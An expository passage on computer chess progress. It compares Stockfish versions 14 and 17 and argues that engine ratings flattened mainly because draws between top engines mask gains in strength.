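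Computing power is a better measure of progress here than ratings, because draws do not compress it. The Stockfish team reports that version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. A sixfold gain is 2.6 doublings in a little over three years, or one every 1.2 years. In Hippke's experiment with Stockfish 3 and 13, the rate was one doubling every 1.6 years. The new figure comes from the developers and concerns analysis instead of matches, so it does not prove that progress in programming sped up, but it shows no sign of a slowdown.

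The same 2.6 doublings added only 75 points to Stockfish's rating between versions 14 and 17 in Computer Chess Index's slowest games, or 29 per doubling. Programs on the Swedish list gained a similar 26 points per doubling from the faster machine. Whether a doubling came from hardware or programming, it added less than half as many points as it had in the 1990s.

The line therefore flattened mostly because the ratings became less sensitive to differences in strength. Programmers kept making engines more efficient, and results from lopsided openings show that the newer versions are stronger. In ordinary games between the best engines, that strength seldom changes the result, because the older engine already plays well enough to draw. The Swedish association also stopped upgrading its hardware, which flattened the line further.

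Progress in winning games from the normal starting position did slow. If perfect play leads to a draw, better rating methods cannot change this, because even an engine that never made a mistake would draw with any opponent that made none in that game.
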